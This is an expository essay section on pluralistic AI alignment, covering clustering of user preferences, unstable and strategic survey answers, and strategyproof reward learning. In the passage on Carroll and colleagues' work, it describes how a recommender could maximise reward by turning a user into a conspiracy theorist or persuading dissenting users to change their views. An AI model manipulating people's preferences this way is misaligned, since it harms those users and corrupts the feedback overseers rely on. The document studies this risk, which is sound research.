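Psychologists face the same problem when they ask whether a disorder is a distinct category or the far end of normal variation. Paul Meehl and his colleagues developed taxometric analysis to compare the two possibilities directly. One version orders people by their answers to one question, splits them into two groups at each point in that order, and compares the groups' average answers to a second question. The difference is largest near the boundary between types if there are two types of people, and near the ends if people vary continuously.

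Researchers then simulate data from each model and see which simulated data look more like the real data. An index summarises the result, from 0 (a continuum fits best) to 1 (categories fit best). *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* tested for a distinct group of unusually unfeeling adolescents. The index averaged 0.316 for the full sample, which favours a continuum, although the procedure had marked out a possible group of 313.

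Researchers can also use the test to check a clustering. *Probing the overarching continuum theory* used a network method to group children with autism or ADHD. The differences in severity between the clusters suggested a continuum, so the researchers added a taxometric analysis. They couldn't repeat it on their second sample because the sample was too small. Developers with a few hundred participants may have the same problem.

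Taxometric studies of clinical traits show that a group can look plausible even when a continuum fits the data better. They don't show how people's preferences about AI are distributed. *Categories or dimensions?* (Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues, 2026) describes taxometric research as limited even for autism, ADHD and language disorders.

### What Kleinberg's theorem proves

People sometimes cite a theorem by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg as proof that clustering can't work. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considers a function that receives only the distances between n points and returns a partition, which is a way of dividing all the points into groups. He lists three properties that such a function might have:

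- **Scale-invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same positive number doesn't change the partition.
- **Richness:** for every possible partition, some set of distances produces it.
- **Consistency:** if the function returns a partition, it returns the same one after distances within groups shrink or stay the same and distances between groups grow or stay the same.

As *Kleinberg’s Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* states the result, for each n ≥ 2 no clustering function satisfies all three.

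The proof is short. By richness, some set of distances d puts every person in a separate group, and another set e puts everyone in one group. We can multiply e by a number large enough to make each distance at least as long as the matching one in d. By scale-invariance, everyone is still in one group. But we can also reach these distances by starting from d and lengthening the distances between people in different groups, so by consistency everyone should still be in a separate group, which contradicts the previous step.

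The theorem shows that every clustering method lacks at least one of the three properties. K-means with a fixed k lacks richness because it can't return any other number of groups. A method that links everyone within a fixed distance lacks scale-invariance. The theorem leaves open whether populations have groups and whether every grouping is arbitrary.

Giving up one of Kleinberg's properties may be reasonable. The blog post *why i dont buy clustering axioms* (2009) disputes the list, and consistency is easy to question. Suppose a group of 100 people with slightly different views tightens into two subgroups of 50, while the distance between the subgroups stays the same. No distance within the original group has grown, so consistency requires the clustering function to keep returning one group, but many analysts would now report two.

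Scale-invariant methods are poorly suited to finding conflict. If every difference between users became a hundred times smaller, such a method would return the same groups, even though the users would almost agree. Developers need to know the size of the differences to calculate regret.

### Five groups in a German survey

Kieslich, Keller and Starke (2021), in *AI-Ethics by Design*, give a difficult real example. They asked German internet users about AI systems that detect tax fraud. Each participant rated eight systems from 1 to 7. The systems differed in which of seven properties they had: explainability, fairness, security, accountability, accuracy, privacy and machine autonomy, meaning no human supervision.

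The researchers ran a separate regression for each of 1,099 people to estimate how much each property raised that person's ratings. The averages were all positive, from 0.32 for machine autonomy to 0.80 for accountability. They then ran k-means on the individual estimates and found five groups:

| Group | Share | What its members wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Ethically Concerned | 31% | All seven properties |
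| Indifferent | 24% | None of them strongly |
| Safety Concerned | 15% | Privacy, security and accountability |
| Fairness Concerned | 15% | Fairness, accuracy and accountability |
| Human in the Loop | 14% | Human supervision |

If these groups are real, averaging their ratings hides an important disagreement. One system got average ratings above 6 from three of the groups but 2.82 from the Human in the Loop group, which liked it less than any of the other seven systems. The system's average, weighted by group size, was about 5.3.

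But the number of groups came from the "elbow" rule, which Tibshirani and Walther (2005) attribute to "statistical folklore". Analysts plot the distances within groups against the number of groups and look for the point where adding more stops reducing the distances much. The rule gave two candidates, five and eleven groups, and Kieslich and colleagues chose five because it was clearer to interpret. They also write that the estimates follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Either overlapping groups or a population with no groups could produce this shape.

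The individual estimates are rough too. Each person gave eight ratings, and a regression with seven properties and a baseline has eight unknowns, so it fits every rating exactly, including careless ones. In this balanced design, changing one rating by a point changes every estimate by a quarter of a point. If ratings typically vary randomly by a point, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.7, which is larger than most of the average effects.

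The researchers also left out 104 people who gave all eight systems the same rating, because a regression can't explain ratings that don't vary. These people look like the clearest cases of indifference. Adding them to the Indifferent group would have made it the largest of the five.

The groups differed in age, education and trust in AI, none of which the researchers had used to form them. For example, the Fairness Concerned were about 41 years old on average and the Human in the Loop group about 50. This suggests that the ratings reflect real differences between people, but it doesn't show that people fall into separate groups. If wariness of unsupervised software increases gradually with age, dividing people at any level of wariness will produce groups with different average ages.

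Even without settling the question, a tax authority deciding whether to have a person supervise the system could count how many people's ratings fell sharply when supervision was missing. That count doesn't depend on k, but the authority would need more ratings from each person to trust it.

### Shared reward functions with personal weights

Developers can also describe each person by degrees instead of assigning them to a group. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, write person i's reward for a reply as a weighted sum of B shared reward functions:

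r_i = w_i1 R_1 + w_i2 R_2 + … + w_iB R_B

Each person's weights are zero or more and add up to 1. Suppose R_1 measures how cautious a reply is and R_2 how complete it is. A careful reply scores 5 on caution and 1 on completeness, and a thorough one scores 2 and 6. A user with weights of 0.7 on caution and 0.3 on completeness values the careful reply at 3.8 and the thorough one at 3.2. A user with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 values them at 2.6 and 4.4. The preference between the two replies changes gradually with the weights and reverses when the weight on caution is 0.625.

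Developers learn the shared functions and everyone's weights together, so that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts each person's recorded choices as well as possible. For a new user, they keep the functions fixed and estimate only that user's weights, which takes far less data than training a new reward model.

Bose and colleagues measured how often LoRe predicted people's choices between new pairs of replies:

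| Data | One reward model for everyone | LoRe |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, close to distinct types | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| Simulated users, most mixed preferences | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| 40 annotators of Reddit summaries | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| 1,286 PRISM participants | 62.5% | 71.0% |

The PRISM result is the most impressive because the participants were real people and LoRe learned their preferences from an average of fewer than four comparisons each. The simulated users are an easier test because the researchers built their preferences as weighted sums of ten existing reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes.

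The model doesn't require preferences to be continuous. The latent types in EM-DPO correspond to people who put all their weight on one function, so real types would appear as clumps of people with nearly the same weights. Developers could fit the shared functions first and look for clumps afterwards. But with only four comparisons per person, errors in the weights could easily make the clumps hard to tell apart.

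LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, which makes conflict harder to find. Its model can't represent one person disliking what another likes unless the shared functions include both a quality and its opposite. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses the same kind of model but allows negative weights.

### Directions from anonymous comparisons

LoRe needs to know which answers came from the same person. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, try to do without this information. For each comparison, the researchers subtract the rejected reply's embedding from the chosen reply's. PCA then finds the directions in which these differences vary most. A new user's preference is a weighted sum of the directions, w = k_1 w_1 + k_2 w_2 + …, with

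k_i = exp(−L_i) / (sum of exp(−L_j) over all directions j)

where L_i measures how badly direction i predicts a few of the user's choices. Directions that predict them well get more weight.

With a small reward model, this raised accuracy on a test of specific preferences from 71.4% to 90.0%, using five comparisons to set the weights for each preference. But random directions weighted in the same way reached 84.8%, so most of the improvement came from having many directions to choose from. The "users" in this test were categories such as humour and scientific rigour, not people.

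The directions PCA finds contain little information about what people want. Suppose reply A scores 3 more than reply B on some feature. The chosen reply's score minus the rejected reply's score is 3 if a person chooses A and −3 if they choose B, but the square is 9 either way. PCA subtracts the average of these differences and then uses their squares and products, so people's choices can affect the directions only through that average. With two equal and opposite groups, the average is zero and the choices have no effect. The directions show how replies differ, but developers still need linked answers to learn what each group wants.

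*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* applies the method to simulated robots and vehicles. It keeps each direction and its reverse, since one user may want more of what another wants less of. Without annotators' identities, it predicted 72% to 94% of new users' choices, depending on the task. But predicting choices was much easier than acting on them. In a kitchen where users could want any of four tasks done, accuracy fell from 78% with identities to 72% without them, while the robot's success rate fell from 66% to 5%. Developers also have to choose the number of directions in advance, as they do with k.

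### Matching the observed vote shares

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) object to fixed groups because preferences depend on context and people with the same recorded traits can still disagree sharply. They propose an ensemble, a small set of reward functions with weights that add up to 1. For each pair of replies, A and B, the functions that score A higher should have a total weight equal to the share of annotators who prefer A. For example, if 70% of annotators prefer A, functions with weights of 0.4 and 0.3 might score A higher, while a third, with a weight of 0.3, scores B higher.

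An ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

average of (ensemble's share for A − annotators' share for A)² ≤ ε

A fairly small ensemble can achieve this. If developers could copy the reward functions of k randomly chosen people, the expected squared error on any pair would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 people it would be at most 0.01, which means a typical error of at most 10 percentage points, however large the population. In practice, nobody can observe these functions. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that always works. They instead train reward models one at a time, each to correct the error that remains.

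On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models matched the annotators' vote shares better than any single reward function that always picks a winner. Such a function is easy to beat because when annotators split 70 to 30, it gives the winner 100%, for a squared error of 0.09. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict a 70% chance, but the researchers didn't compare the ensembles with one.

The ensemble's members also don't correspond to groups of people. Vote shares, like the column totals in the table of four participants, don't show which answers came from the same people. If annotators split 50 to 50 on each of two questions, the members of one ensemble might each give the same answer to both questions, while the members of another might each give opposite answers. Both ensembles would match the vote shares perfectly.

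Small groups can also disappear. Leaving out a 5% group that disagrees with everyone else changes the vote share by 5 percentage points, which adds only 0.0025 to the squared error. Halpern and colleagues show that developers can remove extreme reward functions without losing much calibration. Removing them may keep out harmful views, but it could also remove the minority the developers are looking for.

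*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives each reply an average reward and a spread, which could show how much opinions of it vary. Comparisons alone can't determine both, because doubling all the averages and spreads leaves every predicted choice the same. The researchers therefore add labels showing whether each reply passes two fixed thresholds. If 84% of people rate a reply above 1 and 16% above 3, a bell curve with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 fits. But the method always assumes a bell curve, so two groups with opposing opinions would look like one group with very widely spread opinions. The researchers also took their labels from reward models and AI judges rather than directly from people.

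### Conflict without groups

People can want incompatible things even if no boundary divides them into groups. In the earlier filtering example, users' answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose each user loses 10 points for every unit of distance between the filter's setting and their own answer. If the company must choose one setting for everybody, 0.5 keeps the largest regret as small as possible, but users at 0 and 1 still have a regret of 5, which is above the earlier tolerance of 4.

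Averaging within groups can hide this. With two groups, the lower half loses 2.5 points on average under a setting of 0.5 and would lose 1.25 under its best setting, 0.25. Its regret is 1.25, so the company finds no conflict. With eight groups, the groups at the ends have a regret of 4.06, and the company finds a conflict. The preferences are the same in both cases, so the change in verdict comes entirely from the number of groups, k.

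The company can avoid this problem by calculating regret for individuals instead of groups. At a setting of 0.5, the 20% of users who answered below 0.1 or above 0.9 lose more than 4 points, and no other single setting makes that share smaller. This calculation requires a reasonably accurate estimate of each person's preferences. Developers who have only a few answers per person may get more reliable estimates by averaging over groups, provided they check whether the result changes with k.

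Rough groups can also help a company decide what to offer. If it provides settings of 0.25 and 0.75 and lets users choose, nobody loses more than 2.5 points. K-means finds these two settings, and they are useful even though the population has no distinct groups. A user at 0.49 would get almost the same result from either setting, so it matters little which group the algorithm put them in. The grouping would matter much more if the company assigned the settings itself, or described the two groups to the public as opposing sides.

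## When preferences are unstable

A user who asks for a filter strictness of 0.49 today might ask for 0.6 next week. Every grouping method treats recorded answers as evidence of what people want, so developers need to know why answers change. There are at least four reasons, and each affects the groups differently:

| Reason | Example | Effect on the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | A user who wants a strict filter clicks the wrong button | Real groups look closer together |
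| Answer made up on the spot | A user who has never thought about filtering picks something to finish the survey | People with no view end up in a group |
| Wording or context | A user supports "protecting" people but not "censoring" content | People who saw the same wording can look like a group |
| Lasting change | A user becomes a parent and now wants a strict filter | The groups go out of date |

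### What random slips do

Suppose the chatbot company's users belong to two camps that disagree on every question about filtering. Everyone knows what they want, but each answer has a probability e of coming out the wrong way round. Two members of the same camp give the same answer if neither slips or both do, which has a probability of (1 − e)² + e². Two members of opposite camps give the same answer only if exactly one of them slips, which has a probability of 2e(1 − e). The difference is

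(1 − e)² + e² − 2e(1 − e) = (1 − 2e)²

| Chance of a slip (e) | Agreement within a camp | Agreement between camps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 82% | 18% | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 58% | 42% | 0.16 |

Asking more questions helps because independent slips tend to cancel out. If e is 0.3 and there are 10 questions, allies agree on 5.8 of them on average and opponents on 4.2. The count for any one pair typically varies by about 1.6, which means many pairs of opponents will agree more often than many pairs of allies. With 100 questions, the averages are 58 and 42, and the typical variation is only about 5.

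Slips also make preferences look weaker, and asking more questions doesn't correct this. A reward model fitted to someone who always wants the strict option would estimate a score difference of about 2.2 if they slip 10% of the time, but only 0.85 if they slip 30% of the time. Regret calculated from these scores would be too small, so a real conflict could fall below the tolerance.

### How wording can create a group

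Asking more questions can make matters worse if one influence affects many of a person's answers. Suppose nobody has a settled view on filtering. The company asks half the participants a set of questions about "protecting" users, and asks the other half the same questions reworded to be about "censoring" content. People choose the strict option 70% of the time if they read "protecting" and 30% if they read "censoring".

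Two people who saw the same wording then agree 58% of the time, and two who saw different wordings agree 42% of the time. Two real camps with a slip rate of 0.3 would produce exactly the same rates, so an algorithm that receives only the answers can't distinguish real camps from an effect of the wording. Each extra question makes the false groups clearer. Asking everyone again in the same words wouldn't expose the problem, because the wording would push each person in the same direction both times.

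The company can prevent this by randomising the wording for each question instead of for each participant. Any two people would then agree about half the time, and the false groups would disappear. This doesn't help with people who tend to agree with whatever statement they read, who would look like a strict camp if every statement favoured strictness. Writing half the statements to favour leniency would separate them from people who really want a strict filter.

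In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for effects of wording in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. They identified three pairs of prompts that they judged equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of the 281 cases where one annotator rated both prompts in a pair, the ratings were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But annotators never rated an identical prompt twice, so the 16.7% includes ordinary slips as well as effects of wording.

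### Asking the same people again

Researchers can measure instability directly by repeating questions over days or weeks. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked online participants which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw about 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs, three meant to be easy and three controversial, appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their details to make the repetition less noticeable. They ran two studies, analysing answers from 19 people in the first and 52 in the second, all of whom had answered at least half the questions.

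In the larger study, participants gave their more common answer at least 99% of the time on the easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on the controversial ones. Instability on controversial pairs is about 10% to 18% in the paper's abstract, but about 10% to 14% in the detailed results for pairs that actually divided participants.

This measure makes people look more consistent than they are because it can't fall below 50%. Someone who answered the same question 20 times by tossing a coin would give their more common answer about 59% of the time on average. A more useful figure for finding groups is how often two of a person's answers to the same question differ. The reported averages and standard deviations imply that they differed roughly one time in five on the controversial pairs.

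On one of those pairs, participants chose the first patient 53% of the time, so two different people's answers would differ about half the time. Individuals changed their own answers much less often, so the near-even split mostly reflects persistent disagreement between people (τ is about 0.6).

Participants don't seem to have changed their answers because they rushed. On all three controversial pairs, they took longer when they gave their less common answer, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1. They also changed their answers more when their other choices implied that the two patients had similar claims to the kidney. A participant who considers two patients equally deserving can reasonably choose either one, but Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients are not indifferent. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that a decision matters little to everyone it affects just because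 participants waver on it.

The researchers also trained a separate model on each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of different people agreed on about 74%. The true gap is probably larger than six points, because the models of different people were trained on all of each person's sessions and so had much more data and less random error. Even when a simulated participant followed a fixed rule perfectly, models of separate sessions agreed only about 88% of the time.

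Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger study of the same kind, *Moral Change or Noise?*, and analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on how many details favoured each patient. Models of the same person's sessions also agreed less the further apart the sessions were, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Another 823 people passed the attention checks but completed fewer than three sessions, so the 404 may have been unusually conscientious.

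Judgements of language-model replies may be less stable, though the evidence is limited. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of replies again after three days. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of cases. This rose to 73.9% when they had first called a reply "much better" and fell to 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", but the difference could be due to chance in such a small sample. A switch to "about the same" apparently counted as a change, so some of the changes may not have been reversals.

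If slips were the only cause, 68% self-agreement would mean that e is 0.2. Allies would then agree 68% of the time and opponents 32%, so a few dozen shared questions would be enough to separate the two camps. The researchers used only the "much better" judgements to test their models, which is sensible, but a search for conflict that left out mild preferences would make the population look more divided than it is.

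### People with no opinion

An unstable answer can also come from someone who has no view on the subject. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) studied political opinions that people gave in interviews in 1956, 1958 and 1960. According to the biographical article *Philip Converse*, answers on some issues were so inconsistent that people seemed to be responding almost at random. Converse proposed a "black-and-white" model in which some people have real, unchanging attitudes and everyone else guesses each time. Under this model, anyone who changed sides between the first two interviews was guessing, so their second answer should not predict their third. He later called these unstable views "non-attitudes".

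Other political scientists have replied that much of the instability is measurement error: people have real views, but vague questions measure them badly. The two explanations are hard to tell apart. Suppose 40% of people have a firm view and 60% guess. Then 30% change sides between any two interviews, and 55% give the same answer in all three. The percentages are the same if everyone has a firm view but each answer has an 18.4% chance of being recorded wrongly. In both populations, people who changed sides between the first two interviews have a 50% chance of repeating their second answer in the third.

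More interviews would distinguish the explanations. After ten interviews, 40% of the first population would have given the same answer every time, compared with 13% of the second. Participants in the kidney study answered enough times to check, and the results match neither extreme. On each controversial pair, between 15 and 23 participants were completely or almost completely stable, three or four had stability close to 50%, and the rest were in between.

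The distinction matters for grouping. Suppose the 40% of the first population with firm views are evenly split between strict and lenient filtering. K-means with two groups would put half the participants in each, with three guessers for every two people who hold a firm view. The company might then report that half its users want a strict filter when only a fifth do. If measurement error explained the same answers, the report would be correct.

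*The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) argues that people often build their preferences while answering instead of reporting ones they already have. The evidence includes preference reversals, in which equivalent ways of asking lead to systematically different answers. For example, a person may choose A over B but rate B higher. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if different procedures rank the options differently. People who construct a preference respond to real considerations rather than guessing, but the question affects which considerations come to mind. Developers can test for this effect by collecting both comparisons and ratings from the same people and checking whether the same groups appear in both.

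Ghafouri and colleagues tried to distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences in PRISM, the survey behind the earlier study of what 1,500 people want from AI. They found 44 cases in which one person's scores for identical exchanges with a model differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, including a simple greeting that one person scored 10, 50 and 100, and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of those 14, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or evasive. Because the researchers selected cases for their inconsistency, these counts can't be used to estimate how common either problem is. The classification also depends partly on judging whether the content gives people anything to have a preference about.

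Removing inconsistent participants can remove a real group. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half. Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to judge more permissively. Part of this link could come from the scale, since someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Whatever the cause, the filter would mostly remove people who see less harm, and some of them may hold that view firmly. It is safer to keep everyone in the data, give unstable answers less weight, and report how many people have no clear group.

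### When people change their minds

Some changes in people's answers are not errors. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, many participants relied on fewer details about the patients as the sessions went on. Their earlier answers are a better guide if they were tired and looking for a shortcut, but their later answers are better if they had worked out what mattered most to them. The researchers conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right and that surveys should also ask people for their reasons.

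An AI system can also change a person's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) represents a person as having several possible states of mind, each with its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person between them. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and would score each one at −100. If he became a conspiracy theorist, he would score each one at 100. A recommender system that maximises Bob's total score, using his preferences at each moment, would lose 100 points the first time it showed him a conspiracy theory and gain 100 at every later step. If it plans more than two steps ahead, its best strategy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

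Training the system on Bob's initial preferences would prevent this if he started out uninterested in conspiracy theories. But if he started out as a believer, the system would try to keep him believing in them, even if he began to have doubts. Surveying him again and retraining the system might not help, because he would probably ask for more of the same.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if, in every state of mind he could reach, Bob would consider it at least as good as having no system. In this example, the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

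Bob's two states of mind conflict much as two groups do, because any policy that suits one leaves the other with a large regret. But the system can end this conflict by changing Bob. It could change a minority too, by gradually persuading users who want a strict filter that they don't need one. A later survey would show less conflict, and the company might believe its compromise had worked. To check, the company could survey similar people who hadn't used the chatbot and see whether their views had changed as much. The examples in the paper are invented, so they show why a system might influence people, but not how often real systems do.

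### Replacing the jury

Freedman proposes adaptive pluralistic alignment to keep a system up to date without fully retraining it. Each participant has a personal reward model like those in LoRe. A "jury" of these models ranks several candidate replies, and a voting rule picks the winner. From time to time, developers ask new participants a small selection of the original questions, estimate their weights on the existing reward functions and add their models to the jury.

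In one version, jurors leave after ω rounds of recruitment. Freedman proves that the distance between the jury's preferences and the current population's is at most the sum of three errors. One comes from estimating each juror's weights, and another from having a limited number of jurors. The last is staleness, which is at most

(ω − 1)δ / 2

where δ is the most that the population's preferences can change between rounds. If the company recruits jurors once a year and keeps them for five rounds, their answers are two years old on average and staleness is at most 2δ. Keeping only the latest recruits would reduce staleness to zero but leave a fifth as many jurors.

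Freedman tested the method on simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose moral priorities she specified by hand. Juries from different centuries mostly chose different replies to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When a jury combined all three centuries, the result depended more on the voting rule. On gender equality, the 16th-century jury's favourite reply usually won under two rules, and the 20th-century jury's won under the other two. The test shows that changing the jurors changes the system's answers, but not whether the method would keep up with real changes in values.

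The fixed reward functions may not be able to represent a concern that nobody had when developers first collected the data. The method also deliberately doesn't distinguish between people who change their minds and people who leave. If users who want a strict filter give up on the chatbot, a jury recruited from the remaining users will become more lenient, just as if the company had persuaded everyone. Recruiting jurors from all stakeholders, including former users, would reduce this problem.

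### Which version of a person counts

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The main ways of dealing with unstable preferences differ in which version of Alice they would give authority to.

Asking her the same questions several times over a few weeks and averaging the answers favours her usual preference. Averaging reduces the effect of slips and passing moods, and the spread of her answers shows how firm that preference is. But the average might mostly reflect a habit she wants to break, and it would give little weight to her answers from the one day she resolved to break it.

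Deliberation before voting gives priority to the views Alice would hold after hearing evidence and arguments. It is most useful when people would otherwise make up an answer on the spot, because it gives them time to form a view. But the organisers decide what information people receive, and a discussion influences everyone in the room at once. Like shared wording, it could create a group or make one disappear. Organisers can check for this by holding several separate discussions and seeing whether similar groups emerge. They also have to justify giving considered views more weight than the everyday views of people who never took part. Carroll and colleagues similarly argue that if an objective treats one version of a person as the correct one, somebody has to make a moral judgement about which version that is.

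Surveying people again on a fixed schedule favours Alice's current preferences over her earlier ones. This takes lasting changes into account and keeps a system from following an old survey indefinitely. But it would also cancel her request to be refused fast food, which she made to bind her later self. If the assistant had talked her out of her health concerns between surveys, using her new answers would reward it for doing so.

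A company can combine these methods, for example by repeating some questions within each survey and running a new survey every year. For choices like Alice's, it could let people lock a setting and make them wait a day to unlock it. The delay would protect her resolution from a momentary craving while still letting her change her mind.

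## When people answer strategically

People who know that their answers will shape an AI system may misreport what they want to get a better result. This is called strategic answering. Slips, invented answers and changes of mind also distort preference data, but they are unintentional. A rule for turning answers into a decision is strategyproof if no one can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever everyone else reports.

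### How exaggeration pays

Suppose five users rate how strictly the chatbot should filter, on a scale from 0 to 10, and their honest answers are 2, 3, 4, 8 and 8. One of the users whose honest answer is 8 considers reporting 10 instead.

| Rule for choosing the setting | Everyone is honest | One user at 8 reports 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 5.4 |
| Midpoint of the lowest and highest answers | 5 | 6 |
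| Median | 4 | 4 |

Under the mean, the exaggeration moves the setting 0.4 points towards what this user wants. It moves the setting further under the midpoint, which is the min-max regret choice if everyone loses one point for each point of distance from the setting they want. Min-max regret protects people at the extremes, but it also rewards anyone who pretends to be more extreme than they are.

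The median doesn't move, because it depends only on how many answers lie on each side of it. The user at 8 could change it only by reporting a number below 4, which would make the filter more lenient. The median is strategyproof whenever the options lie on one scale and everyone prefers settings closer to their own. But it leaves the two strictest users 4 points from what they want, compared with 3 under the honest mean. That gap would be the same even if they cared ten times as much as the others.

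### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Many decisions about an AI system don't fit on one scale. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that strategyproof rules are then very hard to find. Their theorem covers any rule that meets these conditions:

- It picks one winner from people's rankings, without using chance.
- At least three options can win.
- People may rank the options in any order.

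Such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which the same person always gets their favourite. With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof without being a dictatorship.

A company that uses people's answers to choose among three or more versions of a chatbot meets these conditions unless it makes the choice partly at random or can rule out some of the rankings people might give. Sorting people into groups first doesn't change this, because the whole procedure, from answers to final choice, is still a voting rule.

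People can manipulate standard reward learning in this way, since it ranks outputs by their Borda count, or average win rate. Suppose 60% of users like strict filtering best, then moderate filtering, then none. The other 40% like moderate filtering best, then strict, then none. If the 40% pretend that they would rather have no filter than a strict one, the win rates change:

| Option | Everyone is honest | The 40% misreport |
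|---|---|---|
| Strict filtering | 80% | 60% |
| Moderate filtering | 70% | 70% |
| No filtering | 0% | 20% |

Moderate filtering now wins, as the 40% wanted. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that annotators have reason to answer this way once they understand how developers combine their answers.

The misreporting also distorts the search for conflicting groups. Everyone in this population actually ranks "no filtering" last, but 40% of users now report ranking "strict filtering" last. A clustering algorithm would find two groups that seem much further apart than the real ones.

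### Rules that use chance or count only votes

The trick above works because the company always gives people the highest-scoring option. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) analyse a model that instead chooses between two replies at random, using the probabilities it learned. They assume that people's values are weighted sums of known features, that annotators never make mistakes, and that the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. Under these assumptions, ordinary training on pooled answers has the same average effect as picking an annotator at random for each question and following that person's choice, so nobody can gain by misreporting.

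If people can have any preferences, classical results show that few rules other than such a random dictatorship are strategyproof. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a wider family of rules is strategyproof when preferences are weighted sums of features. For example, the company can settle each question by a separate majority vote. People can't exaggerate in such a vote because they can say only which side they are on.

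However, these rules ignore how much each person gains or loses. If 90 users would each gain 1 point from a reply and 10 would each lose 50, a majority vote selects the reply, although users lose 410 points overall. A randomly chosen person would select it 90% of the time. The overall loss has no upper limit, since each of the 10 could lose any number of points.

In practice the loss may be smaller. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested random dictatorship on people's choices about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, trolley problems and chatbot replies, and it lost only a limited share of the highest possible total value. In the kidney and food data, people disagreed mostly about how much weight to give each factor, not about whether it should count for or against an option. But random dictatorship left some of the 2,387 annotators of chatbot replies worse off than a coin toss would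 have, as did ordinary training and the policy with the highest total value.

### Strategyproof training from comparisons

The results above assume that developers know people's reported preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) also accounts for errors in estimating preferences from comparisons. In its model, each of N annotators judges a fixed set of n pairs of outputs. An annotator's reward for an output is a weighted sum of d known features, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. A strategic annotator picks a false set of weights and answers as someone with those weights would. Annotators want the final policy to suit them, while the developers want the highest average reward.

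Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor Pessimistic Social Welfare is strategyproof. MaxMin-RLHF tries to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, while Pessimistic Social Welfare maximises a cautious estimate of total reward. Under Pessimistic Social Welfare, a single strategic annotator can in the worst case bring the average reward close to zero when a much better policy was available. In the example behind the proof, the annotator strongly disagrees with everyone else and gains influence by claiming to care about a feature that matters to nobody.

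Without further assumptions, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/N of the best possible average reward, where N is the number of annotators, even with unlimited data. The proof treats training as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose one of ten annotators is a dictator, whose preference alone decides the outcome. The dictator values reply A at 1 and reply B at 0.99, while the other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. The dictator picks A, for an average of 0.1, although B would have given 0.999. This N-fold loss is only the worst case, although the paper's abstract states that any strategyproof method must perform N times worse than the best policy.

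To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions and use medians:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights from that person's own comparisons.
2. Calculate a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median of the annotators' weights. Because the estimates are uncertain, this gives a range of possible medians.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians in the range.

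This method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can shift the medians. Ignoring logarithmic terms, the most an annotator can gain by misreporting is proportional to κ√(d/n). The multiplier κ is large if the annotator's comparisons reveal little about some of the policies that the developers might choose. Asking four times as many questions (n) halves this limit on the gain.

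If the annotators are honest, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

√(d/N) + κ*N√(d/n)

where κ* is a similar multiplier that depends only on the best policy. Adding annotators shrinks √(d/N) but increases N√(d/n). If developers double the number of annotators, they have to ask each one four times as many questions to stop that part from growing.

The guarantees also require that developers can change the average amount of each feature without affecting the others. The best policy then depends only on whether each median weight is positive or negative, which amounts to a majority vote on each feature. If making replies more cautious always makes them less complete, the sizes of the weights matter too, and people may again benefit from exaggerating.

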